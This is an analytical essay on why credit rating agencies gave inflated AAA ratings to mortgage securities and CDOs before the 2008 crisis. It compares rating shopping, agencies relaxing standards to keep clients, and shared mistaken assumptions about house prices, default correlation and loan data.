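The main objection is that shopping among honest agencies can explain why a lone rating was too generous, but the costliest failures were of securities on which two or three agencies agreed. He and colleagues found that 93% of AAA mortgage securities had two or three ratings, which agreed 97% of the time. By 2007, Moody's and S&P each rated more than 90% of new RMBS, so at least 80% of deals carried both of their ratings, and Fitch was the only large agency a bank could have left out of those deals.

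Two published ratings don't rule out shopping, because the bank may have sought more than two. Sangiorgi and Spatt show that shopping is compatible with many published ratings, since sellers who keep looking for good ones will often find several. But shopping is unlikely to be the full explanation. In the earlier example of three agencies with unrelated errors, a bank that shops gets two AAA ratings for only 2.8% of its bad deals. Yet about 80% of the Aaa CDO tranches from 2006 later fell short on their payments. For selection alone to produce that result, banks would have had to bring the agencies roughly 140 bad deals for every sound one.

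It is much more likely that the agencies' errors coincided. That would explain the matching AAA ratings, but it makes shopping a less likely cause of them. The factor √(1−r), and with it the seller's gain from choosing among agencies, shrinks as their errors become more alike and reaches zero when the errors are identical.

The agencies' published ratings suggest that sellers gained little by picking the most favourable ones. In Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample, Moody's and S&P gave the same grade to 70% of the tranches they both rated. The gaps on the rest were typically small, so a seller who always picked the higher of the two ratings would have gained less than half a notch on average. By comparison, Moody's downgrades of structured securities in 2008 averaged 5.6 notches. The agencies may have disagreed more than the sample shows, since it cannot include ratings that banks suppressed,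 but they would have had to disagree far more to account for downgrades of that size.

A bank could get around part of this problem by choosing among deals as well as among agencies. Suppose it drafts ten equally risky versions of a CDO and sells the one that two agencies' models rate highest on average. If the models' errors are independent and have a standard deviation of one notch, the chosen version's ratings will be about 1.1 notches too high. If the two models make identical errors, the figure rises to about 1.5, so correlation makes the bias worse here. This bias arises even when both agencies are honest and both ratings are published. Banks did adjust their deals in response to preliminary ratings, so this extension of the theory is plausible, but it still explains far less than five notches unless the models' errors were much larger than in this example.

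The remaining possibility is that banks' freedom to choose agencies changed the ratings themselves. Sangiorgi and Spatt cite a 2007 press report that Moody's share of commercial mortgage deals fell from 75% to 25% after it raised its standards. They also cite later evidence that CDOs with more ratings were more likely to default. Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that if a bank can threaten to hire only one of two agencies, both may adopt lenient standards to avoid losing its business. The bank can then publish both ratings without hiding anything. This explanation departs from the shopping theory, which assumes that agencies rate honestly rather than lower their standards to keep business.

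## The view that agencies relaxed their standards to keep clients

In rating catering, an agency relaxes its standards to win or keep a client. This misleads investors even if they see every rating the seller obtained, because the agency never issues the lower rating its standards called for. Catering could also explain why agencies gave matching AAA ratings, which shopping among honest agencies explains poorly. Under catering, each agency has a reason to move its standards towards those of the most lenient agency.

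Catering depends on the client's freedom to go elsewhere, so banks may have shopped among agencies that were also catering to them. Distinguishing catering from shopping requires evidence from inside the agencies about whether they published higher ratings than their own methods implied.

### The agency's choice

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, modelled catering to clients as a choice between a fee now and profits later. An agency privately judges whether an investment is good or bad, with a known probability of being right. It then proposes a rating to the seller, who pays the fee only if they choose to publish the rating. No seller pays to publish a bad rating, so an agency that judges an investment bad and says so earns nothing from that deal.

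Good investments never default in the model, and bad ones sometimes do. After a default, investors find out whether the agency believed its own rating. They forgive an honest mistake, but if the agency called an investment good after judging it bad, they ignore its ratings from then on. The agency therefore inflates a rating when

fee > chance that the investment defaults × future profits it would lose.

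Half of the investments in the model are bad. If the agency's judgement is right 90% of the time, an investment it judges bad has a 90% chance of being bad. If bad investments default 20% of the time, the chance that this investment defaults is 90% × 20% = 18%.

How much the agency can charge for a rating depends on who is buying the investment. Some investors in the model are "trusting" and take every rating at face value. The others are sophisticated and know what the agency stands to gain. Bolton and colleagues suggest that pension fund managers might be trusting, since their pay depends little on how their investments turn out, and that hedge funds might be sophisticated. When an agency calls everything good, sophisticated investors learn nothing from its ratings, so only trusting investors pay extra because of a good rating. The more trusting investors there are, the more a seller will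 pay for the rating.

Suppose, to simplify the model's pricing, that a good rating would raise an extra $1 million if every investor were trusting, and proportionally less otherwise. Half of the investors are trusting, so the agency can charge $500,000 for a good rating. The agency has judged the deal bad, and it would lose $4 million in future profits if investors caught it rating the deal as good. The chance of being caught is 18%, so the expected loss is 18% × $4 million = $720,000. This is more than the fee, so the agency reports honestly. The table shows what happens when one or two of these numbers change.

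| Situation | Fee | Chance of default | Future profits at stake | Expected loss | Agency's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $500,000 | 18% | $4 million | $720,000 | honest |
| Three quarters of investors are trusting | $750,000 | 18% | $4 million | $720,000 | inflates |
| Bad investments default half as often | $500,000 | 9% | $4 million | $360,000 | inflates |
| A second agency enters | $200,000 | 18% | $1.5 million | $270,000 | honest |
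| A second agency enters and future profits fall further | $200,000 | 18% | $1 million | $180,000 | inflates |

A boom is likely to bring both of the changes in the second and third rows. Investors check less when little is going wrong, and with fewer defaults, an inflated rating is less likely to be exposed. Bolton and colleagues cite findings by Adam Ashcraft and two co-authors that fit this prediction. Between 2005 and mid-2007, as sales of mortgage bonds surged, the agencies required smaller cushions under AAA tranches relative to the risk of the loans. They later downgraded those bonds far more than earlier ones. But honest agencies could have produced the same pattern if several good years had made their forecasts too optimistic.

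In the model, more accurate analysis has no clear effect on an agency's honesty. It raises the fee for a good rating, because trusting investors value the rating more, but it also means a deal the agency has judged bad is more likely to default.

Adding a second agency can make inflated ratings more or less likely, as the last two rows of the table show. A second good rating adds less to what investors will pay than the first one did, so each agency can charge less for an inflated rating than a monopolist could. But competition also reduces the future profits that each agency would lose if caught. When Bolton and colleagues extended the model to two periods, so that the profits at stake were the next period's fees, the two effects cancelled out, and agencies inflated under the same condition whether there was one of them or two.

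In this model, a second agency does harm mainly by letting the seller shop for ratings. Bolton and colleagues calculate that one honest agency serves the market better than two honest agencies, which in turn serve it better than a monopolist that inflates its ratings. The claim that competing agencies lower each other's standards is plausible but needs separate evidence.

### Why reputation might not be enough

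The future profits in the worked case are far too small for a real agency. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006, and its operating margin had been above 50% for six years. If an agency has $1 billion of future profits at stake, lying for a $500,000 fee is profitable only when the chance of losing those profits is below 0.05%. The agencies made this argument themselves, saying they would never risk their reputation for a single client.

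The argument is weaker when applied to an agency's standards, which cover many deals at once. Suppose a stricter standard would cost the agency 200 deals a year at $500,000 each, or $100 million a year. Being lenient is then more profitable if the chance of losing the $1 billion is below 10%. Business was also concentrated among a few clients. In a sample of subprime RMBS that the SEC examined, 12 banks had arranged 80% of the deals, so an agency that offended one large bank could lose the fees from many future deals.

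The model also assumes that investors can always tell a lie from a mistake after a default, which Bolton and colleagues call somewhat extreme. This makes punishment more reliable than it is in practice. An agency whose AAA bond defaults can usually say that its forecast was reasonable but wrong. It is safer still if its competitors gave the same rating, because investors have no obviously better agency to turn to.

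In the model in *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009), fear of losing its reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. An agency that earns most of its money from rating ordinary corporate bonds has a lot to lose if investors stop believing it. Once complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and when its reputation is good enough, it always inflates its ratings. Inflated ratings are more valuable when investors believe them, so the agency can build up trust with accurate ratings and later use up that trust by inflating them.

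This could explain why the trouble came decades after sellers began paying for ratings, since mortgage securities and CDOs became a large business only in the few years before the crisis. In support, Mathis and colleagues found that the share of subprime RMBS that the three agencies rated AAA had risen over the previous eight years. This is weak evidence of catering to clients, because the share would also have risen if the agencies had honestly come to expect smaller losses. The paper's model has only one agency, so it can't show how a competitor would change the outcome.

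### Matching ratings from different assumptions

The most direct test of catering is Griffin, Nickerson and Tang's *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013). It starts with 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, whose AAA tranches were worth $1.8 trillion. Moody's and S&P both rated 84.7% of the AAA capital that at least one of them rated. Among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, 96.3% by value had AAA ratings from both.

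Sellers had a reason to pay for a second rating. Investors demanded 0.04 to 0.05 percentage points more interest on the AAA tranches of CDOs that only one of Moody's and S&P had rated. On an average deal, with $547 million of AAA tranches lasting seven years, even 0.04 points added about $1.5 million in interest, three times the typical $500,000 rating fee. The extra interest applied only to deals that S&P had rated without Moody's, while deals that Moody's had rated without S&P paid about the same interest as deals with both ratings.

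Griffin and colleagues found that CDOs with two ratings did worse on average than CDOs with only one. The shopping theory predicts the opposite, and investors who paid more for two ratings expected the opposite too. The researchers counted "events of default", breaches of a CDO's contract such as a missed interest payment. After adjusting for the year, the type of assets and the interest paid at issue, the odds of such an event for a CDO with only one of the two ratings were 0.37 times the odds for a CDO with both.

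Benmelech and Dlugosz had found the opposite, but they studied the securities inside CDOs rather than the CDOs themselves, and their data stopped in January 2008, before most of the downgrades. Griffin and colleagues followed ratings until June 2010. When they limited their sample to CDOs built from asset-backed securities, the kind whose contents Benmelech and Dlugosz had examined, CDOs with two ratings still did worse.

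The comparison has limits. Only 11.1% of the CDOs had just one of the two ratings, and they may have differed from the rest in ways the adjustments missed. The gap also came mainly from deals issued in 2006 and 2007. Before that, deals with two ratings did about as well as the others or slightly better. Griffin and colleagues suggest that banks may have sought two ratings for their marginal deals, or aimed those deals at less sophisticated buyers. But if the second agency had rated deals honestly, it should have screened out some of the bad ones, and there is no sign that it did.

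Griffin and colleagues then looked at how the agencies reached the same grades. They collected the first monitoring reports that Moody's and S&P wrote on 716 CDOs, which list the assumptions behind each agency's calculations. The two agencies' estimates of how likely the assets were to default differed by 30.3% on average. Their estimates of default correlation, the tendency of the assets to default together, differed by 57.2%.

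To check whether these gaps offset each other, the researchers put both agencies' assumptions through the same model, a close copy of S&P's, and compared how much of each deal could be rated AAA. The results differed by an average of 6% of the deal, and Moody's assumptions were more lenient in 63% of cases. A junior CDO tranche might be only 2% to 5% of a deal, so a difference of this size could decide whether an entire tranche deserved its rating.

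Ratings shopping among honest agencies can't easily explain this. Agencies that disagreed so much about the risks should have disagreed about the grades too, at least on deals where the bank had aimed for the smallest cushion that would earn AAA. Yet they nearly always gave the same grade, so at least one of them must often have published a rating that its own model did not support.

### Adjustments towards the rival's result

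Griffin and colleagues measured how much each agency used judgement to adjust its model's results. They compared the share of each deal that the agency rated AAA with the share that its model supported. If the model supported 70% and the agency granted 80%, the adjustment was 10 percentage points.

Each agency tended to make larger upward adjustments when its competitor's model supported more AAA than its own. When Moody's model supported 10 points more AAA than S&P's, S&P's upward adjustment was about 7 points larger than when the two models agreed. When S&P's model supported 10 points more than Moody's, Moody's upward adjustment was about 3.5 points larger. These estimates control for the type of deal, the year and the risk of the assets.

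Either agency could relax its standards to keep a client without seeing the other's work. Both published their methods, so an analyst at one could estimate what the other would accept. A bank could also tell one agency the other's preliminary view.

The innocent explanation is that the adjustments reflected real information. A CDO might have an unusually good manager, or extra protection that the model did not include. If Moody's model included a factor that S&P's did not, S&P's analysts might have noticed it independently and raised their rating. This would bring S&P's rating closer to Moody's even if the analysts were not trying to win or keep business.

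S&P also made downward adjustments when its own model was more generous than Moody's. This seems to count against the view that it was trying to please clients, since an agency doing that has no reason to be stricter than its model. Griffin and colleagues answer that the bank may have caused the difference by designing the deal around Moody's. For example, if Moody's would accept a AAA tranche of 80% and S&P's model would allow 85%, the bank might propose 80%. When S&P approved that tranche, the data would show a downward adjustment of 5 points even though S&P never asked for more protection. Tranche sizes give this explanation some support. On average, they were 6.5 points away from what Moody's model implied and 8.4 points away from what S&P's implied.

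Deals with large upward adjustments later held up worse than other deals, which is evidence against the innocent explanation that the adjustments added useful information. An S&P adjustment that was one standard deviation larger raised the odds of a more severe S&P downgrade by 93%. For Moody's, the increase was 32% to 42%.

If S&P had originally judged a deal's assets to be riskier than Moody's did, it tended to downgrade the deal further than Moody's did once the crisis began. Griffin and colleagues interpret this as each agency returning to its first assessment after the pressure to win the deal had gone. The result was not statistically significant in a version of the test without controls for several waves of downgrades.

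This evidence strongly suggests that the adjustments were unhelpful, but it is weaker evidence that they were dishonest. An analyst who sincerely overestimated a manager's skill would also have granted too much AAA, and the deal would still have suffered later. A larger AAA tranche is more exposed to losses, whatever the analyst's motive. The measurements are also somewhat uncertain, because Moody's did not disclose its model's output and the researchers had to reconstruct it from published documents. Griffin and colleagues accept that they can't entirely rule out other interpretations.

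Honest error does not explain as well why S&P's adjustments followed Moody's model. If S&P thought that Moody's was measuring risk better, it could have changed its own method instead of departing from it deal by deal. Even if S&P deferred to Moody's in good faith rather than to protect its business, the two ratings were not separate opinions, and investors were mistaken to count them as two checks.

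Investors seem not to have noticed the agencies' adjustments. The interest rate on AAA tranches when they were issued was unrelated to the size of either agency's adjustment, or to how much the agencies disagreed about the assets.

### S&P's adjustments and its second look

Two of the three researchers had already studied S&P's adjustments on their own. According to Bolton and colleagues' summary of an early draft of that work, nearly all the adjustments were upward, and they grew from 6% of the deal in 2003 to 18.2% in 2007. They added an average of $12.58 million to the value of a CDO. Neither of the obvious justifications, the quality of the manager and the surplus interest available to cover losses, could explain which deals got larger adjustments. The largest went to deals for which the model supported little AAA, where a bank would have needed the most help.

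Griffin and Tang, in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, looked for the effect of commercial pressure by comparing two departments of S&P. The ratings department dealt with the banks and graded new CDOs. The surveillance department monitored the CDOs afterwards with the same model but did not have to bring in business. The comparison covered 355 CDOs for which surveillance had reported within 180 days of the original rating.

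The surveillance analysts were more pessimistic. They judged the assets to be at least one notch worse in 36.8% of the CDOs and at least one notch better in only 9.9%. They also assumed that defaults were more likely to happen together. These two changes raised the losses that a AAA tranche had to withstand from 32.5% of the pool to about 34%. The deals for which they raised the assumed correlation most later had more downgrades, so the department under less commercial pressure was also more accurate.

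A CDO's second assessment could be less favourable than its first for innocent reasons. Its manager had often not finished buying the assets when the agency rated it, and the assets could have got worse in the meantime. But Griffin and Tang found that the gap between the two assessments remained among CDOs that had bought nearly all their assets, and that it was already large before 2007. They estimated that about a fifth of the AAA tranches would have failed S&P's test for AAA by the time of the first surveillance report. S&P had not downgraded any of them by then. That inaction is harder to defend than the original optimism, because S&P's own staff had produced the less favourable figures.

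The agencies said they had made a mistake in good faith. They accepted that they had assumed too little correlation, but said they had based their assumptions on historical data and that conflicts of interest had not influenced them. Deven Sharma, the president of S&P, told Congress in October 2008 that its data and assumptions had "significantly underestimated the severity" of what followed. The main assumptions could well have been good-faith mistakes, but that does not explain why two departments of one company, using the same model, got results that differed consistently in one direction.

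### What people inside the agencies said

Two former managing directors at Moody's described the pressure to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2010. Gary Witt said that banks were quite willing to threaten to drop an agency from a deal to get their way on a disputed point. Eric Kolchinsky said that while he ran the group rating CDOs of asset-backed securities, he was able to refuse just one particularly questionable deal. The banker found another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

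Kolchinsky also told the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that in September 2007 he learned Moody's was about to make deep cuts to its ratings of 2006 subprime bonds, while his group was still using the old ratings to grade new CDOs. He said that his manager would not act, that he went to a more senior manager, and that Moody's then changed its procedure. He lost his position about a month later. In 2009 he accused Moody's of still knowingly giving inflated ratings to some complex securities. Moody's denied it, as a paper from the Manhattan Institute noted at the time.

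Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's RMBS ratings until 2005, testified that S&P had developed a better model for predicting mortgage defaults, based on records of far more loans. He said S&P had not put it into use because managers did not expect it to bring in more revenue. If clients don't pay for accuracy, an agency can let its methods fall behind without any bank threatening it and without deciding to favour a particular deal.

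These witnesses knew the business well, but they spoke after the collapse, and Kolchinsky had a grievance against his former employer. Internal messages from before the crisis don't have that problem. In an August 2004 email that the Senate subcommittee published, an S&P manager arranged a meeting to discuss changing the criteria for some CDOs "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". In March 2005, another S&P employee complained that the new mortgage model could have come out months earlier if staff had not had to "massage" the subprime figures "to preserve market share".

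In the best-known message, from April 2007, an analyst at one of the agencies wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". That shows contempt for the work and a belief that the agency would turn nothing away, but it doesn't show that anyone changed a rating. The emails about criteria and market share are better evidence because they connect a commercial worry to a particular decision about standards. But investigators chose them from a very large collection of documents, so they can't show how common such decisions were.

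### The settlements with the Justice Department

In February 2013 the US Justice Department sued S&P for fraud over its ratings of RMBS and CDOs. S&P denied deliberately keeping ratings high. It said it had studied the same subprime data as the rest of the market, including government officials who had thought the problem was contained. It added that another agency had independently given the same rating to every CDO the department had raised with it. That agreement is weak evidence for S&P's defence if the agencies were adjusting towards each other.

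S&P settled with the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia in February 2015 for $1.375 billion. In an agreed statement of facts, it acknowledged that it had promised investors ratings unaffected by its business relationships, and that its decisions about testing and introducing updates to its CDO model had depended partly on how the updates would affect its business with issuers. In 2007, it had kept issuing and confirming ratings without allowing for downgrades it expected to make to the underlying bonds. S&P did not admit breaking the law, and said it had settled to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a trial. It also withdrew its claim that the government had sued in retaliation for its 2011 downgrade of American government debt.

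In January 2017, Moody's agreed to pay nearly $864 million to settle with the US Justice Department, 21 states and the District of Columbia. It acknowledged that it had used a more lenient standard for some structured securities than the one it had published, and that it had not told investors about the difference. Moody's said the agreement contained no finding that it had broken the law and no admission of liability, and that it stood behind the integrity of its ratings.

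S&P's statement is the stronger evidence of catering because it includes a commercial reason for a decision about standards. Moody's misinformed investors by using a softer standard that it had not published, but that alone does not show why it did so. No court ruled on the department's fraud claims against either company, and a large payment does not prove guilt, since a company may pay to end a case it thinks it could win.

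### How much of the failure catering could explain

The adjustments were large enough to affect many ratings, but most of the losses on the worst CDOs would have happened without them. Suppose S&P's model supported a AAA tranche of 60% for a CDO issued in 2007, and S&P allowed 78%. That 18-point increase is close to the average adjustment for that year. The lower tranches, which absorb losses first, would shrink from 40% of the deal to 22%. Cordell and colleagues put the average loss on mortgage CDOs issued in 2007 at 84%. At that loss rate, AAA investors would lose 62 of their 78 points, or 79%. If S&P had followed its model, they would have lost 44 of 60 points, or 73%.

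Mortgage CDOs of all years lost 65% on average, and for these the same adjustment raises the loss on the AAA tranche from 42% to 55%. This is a real difference, but an investor who loses 42% on a AAA security has still been badly misled. These figures suggest that the errors in the models were larger than the agencies' departures from the models. They are only a rough guide, because they apply an adjustment measured across many kinds of CDO to losses on mortgage CDOs.

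Catering could still explain more of the failure if commercial pressure also shaped the models. S&P's admission about its CDO updates and the email about its mortgage model indicate that such pressure sometimes did. But this evidence doesn't show how much stricter the models would have been without that pressure, or whether stricter models would have allowed for a nationwide fall in house prices of nearly a third.

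## The view that the agencies shared the same mistaken assumptions

On this view, the agencies failed together because they had learned from the same history, made similar forecasts and worked from the same loan files. An agency that sincerely expects house prices to hold up will give AAA ratings to bonds that a crash would ruin, and a second agency with the same expectation will do the same. This can happen even if neither agency is trying to please a client and the seller has no harsh rating to hide.

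### A record from good years

Rising house prices hide bad loans. Suppose a borrower owes $190,000 on a house worth $200,000 and can't keep up the payments. If prices have risen by 10%, the borrower can sell for $220,000 and repay the lender in full. If prices have fallen by 20%, the house sells for $160,000 and the lender loses $30,000. The borrower is equally unreliable in both cases, but the lender records a loss only in the second.

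Most of the records on subprime loans came from years of rising house prices. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, note that subprime lending grew from $96.8 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, so there was little history to learn from. The existing history was reassuring. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, found that only about 10% of loans made in 2005 with little or no proof of income were at least 60 days behind on payments two years later. They also found that more than 80% of borrowers with poor credit scores who took out loans before 2006 had repaid or stayed out of serious trouble. Failure rates on every type of risky loan then rose at about the same time. An agency that studied the earlier loans could have accurately estimated how often such loans default while prices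 rise, then wrongly assumed that the same rate would hold in all conditions.

Fitch seems to have done something like this. Coval and colleagues quote Robert Rodriguez, head of the investment firm First Pacific Advisors, describing a conference call that Fitch held on March 22, 2007. Fitch's staff said their model assumed that house prices would rise by a low or middling single-digit percentage each year, as they had for 50 years. Rodriguez's colleague asked what would happen if prices stayed flat, and they said the model would start to break down. They said it would break down completely if prices fell by 1% or 2% a year for a long time, and the damage might reach AA or AAA tranches.

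This is an investor's account of a phone call, and it covers only one agency. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) quotes S&P's later testimony to Congress that it had assumed some decline in the housing market, using data going back to the Great Depression. The actual decline was worse than S&P had assumed.

### Two bonds that may default together

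A mistaken view of house prices does more damage to a pool of loans than to a single loan, because it affects every loan in the pool at once. Coval and colleagues explain this with two bonds. Each has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools them and sells two $1 tranches. The junior tranche loses everything if either bond defaults, while the senior tranche loses only if both do.

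If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche has a 10% × 10% = 1% chance of default. If the bonds always default together, it has a 10% chance, so it is no safer than either bond. For a default correlation of r between these extremes, the chance is

1% + 9% × r.

At r = 0.2 it is 2.8%, and at r = 0.5 it is 5.5%. An analyst who knows exactly how risky each bond is can therefore still misjudge the senior tranche's risk by a factor of ten. Rating CDOs required the agencies to estimate how likely defaults were to happen together, which they had not needed to do for most of their history, when they graded companies one at a time.

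Uncertainty about the default rate itself also makes the senior tranche riskier. Suppose the analyst's estimate of 10% is an average of two equally likely cases, one where both bonds have a 5% chance of default and one where both have a 15% chance. The chance that both default is then the average of 0.25% and 2.25%, which is 1.25% instead of 1%. The difference is small with two bonds, but in a large pool the bad luck of individual borrowers mostly averages out, so a mistake about the common default rate accounts for much more of the risk.

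### Errors that grow in re-pooled debt

To see how far small errors could spread, Coval and colleagues simulated 40 CDOs, each holding 100 bonds. Every bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and repaid half its value if it did. The default correlation within each CDO was 0.2. The junior tranche absorbed losses up to 6% of the pool, the mezzanine tranche the next 6%, and the senior tranche the rest. The researchers then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches into a second CDO and divided it at the same points. CDOs built from subprime RMBS tranches had the same two-layer structure.

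On these assumptions, the mezzanine tranche of an ordinary CDO received the lowest investment-grade rating, and the mezzanine tranche of the re-pooled CDO received AAA. Coval and colleagues then changed the default rate or the correlation and rated everything again. The table gives the grades without pluses and minuses.

| What the bonds turned out to be like | Ordinary CDO, senior | Ordinary CDO, mezzanine | Re-pooled CDO, mezzanine |
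|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed (5% default, correlation 0.2) | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| 7.5% default | AAA | B | BBB |
| 10% default | A | CCC | too low to rate |
| Correlation 0.4 | A | BB | B |
| Correlation 0.6 | BBB | B | C |

The re-pooled tranche is so fragile because the CDO behind it holds only narrow mezzanine tranches of other pools. With a 5% default rate and half the money recovered, a pool loses 2.5% on average, well below the 6% at which its mezzanine tranche starts to lose money. At a 10% default rate, the average loss is 5%, so even a slightly bad year pushes losses past 6%. The value of a typical mezzanine tranche then falls by about 8%, which uses up the re-pooled CDO's 6% junior cushion, and that CDO's AAA-rated mezzanine tranche loses half its expected payout. The senior tranche of an ordinary CDO loses only 0.01%, although its rating still falls to A because the highest grades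 allow for so little loss.

This fits the contrast between real AAA RMBS, which repaid almost everything, and the AAA tranches of mortgage CDOs, which lost more than half their value. The simulation doesn't use market data, so it can't be used to measure the agencies' errors. It does show that the errors didn't have to be large to make a AAA rating on re-pooled debt badly wrong.

In one respect, the simulation understates the risk of real CDOs, because it assumes that the 40 pools are independent. In the CDOs from 2005 to 2007 that Benmelech and Dlugosz studied, RMBS and similar securities made up 70% of the contents on average, and tranches of other housing CDOs made up another 19%. Around three quarters of the mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006, so borrowers in different pools had bought at similar prices and would suffer from the same fall in prices. Banks also designed these CDOs in much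 the same way, so a single mistake in a rating model affected all of them.

### How much a panel of advisers is worth

The two-bond formula also applies to two raters. In the earlier example, each agency wrongly gives AAA to one bad deal in ten, and an investor who requires two AAA ratings hopes to cut that risk to 1%. If the correlation between the agencies' mistakes is 0.8, the chance that both are wrong about a bad deal is 1% + 9% × 0.8 = 8.2%, so the second rating removes less than a fifth of the risk.

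A more general formula covers any number of advisers who each estimate a quantity, such as the loss on a pool. Suppose there are n of them. Each is right on average, their errors all have the same variance σ², and any two errors have correlation r. An investor averages their estimates. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

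σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m independent advisers would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent advisers that the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Three advisers with r = 0.8 are worth about 1.15 independent ones (3/2.6). The last column of the table shows 1/r, the limit as the panel grows.

| Correlation of errors | 2 advisers | 3 advisers | 10 advisers | Limit |
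|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

An investor would learn more from two independent agencies than from a thousand whose errors have a correlation of 0.8. The same arithmetic applies to any panel, including one made up of AI models.

The formula assumes that the advisers are equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated and that the investor gives them equal weight. If one adviser is much better than the others, the investor should listen mainly to that one. The formula also assumes that each adviser is right on average, the least safe assumption for 2008. If every agency's loss estimate is ten points too low for the same reason, the average is also ten points too low, whatever the value of r. The formula measures only how much averaging reduces the advisers' scattered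 errors, so it overstates the accuracy of a panel with a common bias.

Investors also can't easily estimate r from past results. Suppose each agency's individual errors have a standard deviation of one notch, and an error about house prices that all the agencies share has a standard deviation of two. The shared error accounts for four fifths of the variance, so r = 0.8. But as long as house prices move as expected, the shared error stays close to zero, and the errors that investors can see look almost independent. Someone who checked the agencies' records in 2005 could reasonably have concluded that their three ratings were nearly as informative as three independent ones.

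### False information in the loan files

The agencies also shared any errors in the loan data. A growing share of borrowers took out low-documentation loans, which let them state their income without proving it with tax returns or payslips. Some had innocent reasons, such as wanting a quicker decision. But Ashcraft and colleagues cite a survey, reported in 2006, in which mortgage brokers said borrowers often used these loans to exaggerate their income or to conceal that someone with poor credit earned part of it.

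Suppose a borrower earns $40,000 a year, claims to earn $80,000, and takes out a loan that costs $24,000 a year. The payments are 60% of the borrower's actual income, but every agency that relies on the file will calculate 30%. A better model or a third opinion based on the same file won't correct this. The agencies' errors will be perfectly correlated unless one of them checks the facts itself.

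Banks and mortgage lenders, not only borrowers, may have misreported information. In 2010 New York's attorney general was reportedly investigating whether eight banks had misled the agencies, partly by giving them false information about the loans. Griffin and colleagues also point to research on misrepresentation by mortgage lenders, which could have made the assets of mortgage CDOs look better than they were. But the investigation alone doesn't prove that the banks misled the agencies, and evidence of false data doesn't establish how much of the agencies' error came from it.

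The agencies also had some warning. Arturo Cifuentes, a former Moody's executive, told the Senate subcommittee in 2010 that even the mainstream press had reported enough evidence of fraud by 2004, and clearly by 2005. He was speaking with hindsight, but the files recorded which loans lacked documents. An agency could not know which of those borrowers had lied, but it could have asked for a larger cushion against losses in pools with many such loans.

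### What the ratings left out

Ashcraft and colleagues tested whether the ratings fully reflected the information that the files did contain. They studied 3,144 deals from 2001 to 2007, backed by 12.1 million subprime and "Alt-A" loans. The sample covered nearly 90% of such deals. Alt-A borrowers generally had better credit than subprime borrowers but often lacked full paperwork. For each deal, the researchers measured the cushion beneath the AAA tranches. When the agencies disagreed, the researchers used the strictest rating, so even the most cautious agency had missed any weakness they found.

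They then built a deliberately simple model to predict how many of a deal's loans would be seriously behind on payments within a year. It used only characteristics that the agencies also considered, such as credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. To avoid hindsight, they estimated the model separately for each half-year of new deals, using data that ended three months before the period began.

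Ratings did contain information, since deals with larger cushions generally had more defaults, as they should. But the agencies hadn't used everything in the files, because the simple model's predictions still helped to explain defaults among deals with the same cushions. A predicted default rate that was 10% higher went with 8% to 15% more early defaults. Deals with many low-documentation loans did worse even after allowing for the model's prediction. Both patterns appeared in every year's deals from 2001 onwards, including years whose deals did well overall, so the crash can't have created them.

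In most years, the simple model also explained more of the differences in early defaults than the cushions did. The comparison is a little unfair to the agencies, because Ashcraft and colleagues built their model to predict early defaults, while a rating is about losses over the life of a bond. But the agencies had more data and far more staff.

The change in cushions over time is also hard to blame on the crash. Michael Kanef of Moody's told the Senate in 2007 that the agency had raised its loss forecasts and cushions for subprime pools by about 30% between 2003 and 2006. Ashcraft and colleagues confirm that subprime cushions grew until the end of 2004, but the cushions then stayed roughly level until mid-2007 while the loans became much riskier. After adjusting for that risk, the researchers found that the subprime AAA cushion had shrunk by 13 percentage points.

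About half of the decline came from the slowdown in house prices. The slowdown made the loans riskier, but the agencies didn't ask for more protection. Agencies that try to keep ratings steady through ups and downs might have ignored it in good faith, though this doesn't explain the other half. Another innocent explanation is that they reacted late. Early defaults had been high on loans from 2001 and 2002 and low on those from 2003 to 2005. Competing agencies that adjusted their standards to the same recent results would therefore all have been strict in 2004 and lenient in 2006. Bolton and colleagues say the decline fits their model of commercial pressure, but Ashcraft and colleagues call their own results inconclusive on the role of incentives.

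### Whether beliefs explain more than incentives

Foote and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Boston and Atlanta, reject the popular account in which people inside the mortgage business knowingly sold bad loans to outsiders who didn't understand them. Low-documentation loans, loans with small deposits and the sale of loans to investors had all existed for decades, so none of them can easily explain why the trouble came when it did. Foote and colleagues argue that people came to believe house prices would keep rising quickly. Anyone who believed that had reason to lend to borrowers with poor credit, because the house would cover the debt.

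The best evidence offered for this view is a forecast by analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, described in a passage quoted by Econlib (2013). The analysts estimated the losses on subprime loans under several paths for house prices, and their estimates for a fall in prices were accurate. But they thought a fall was unlikely, giving a 5% probability to the "meltdown" scenario, the only path on which any AAA tranche was in danger, and 15% to a milder decline.

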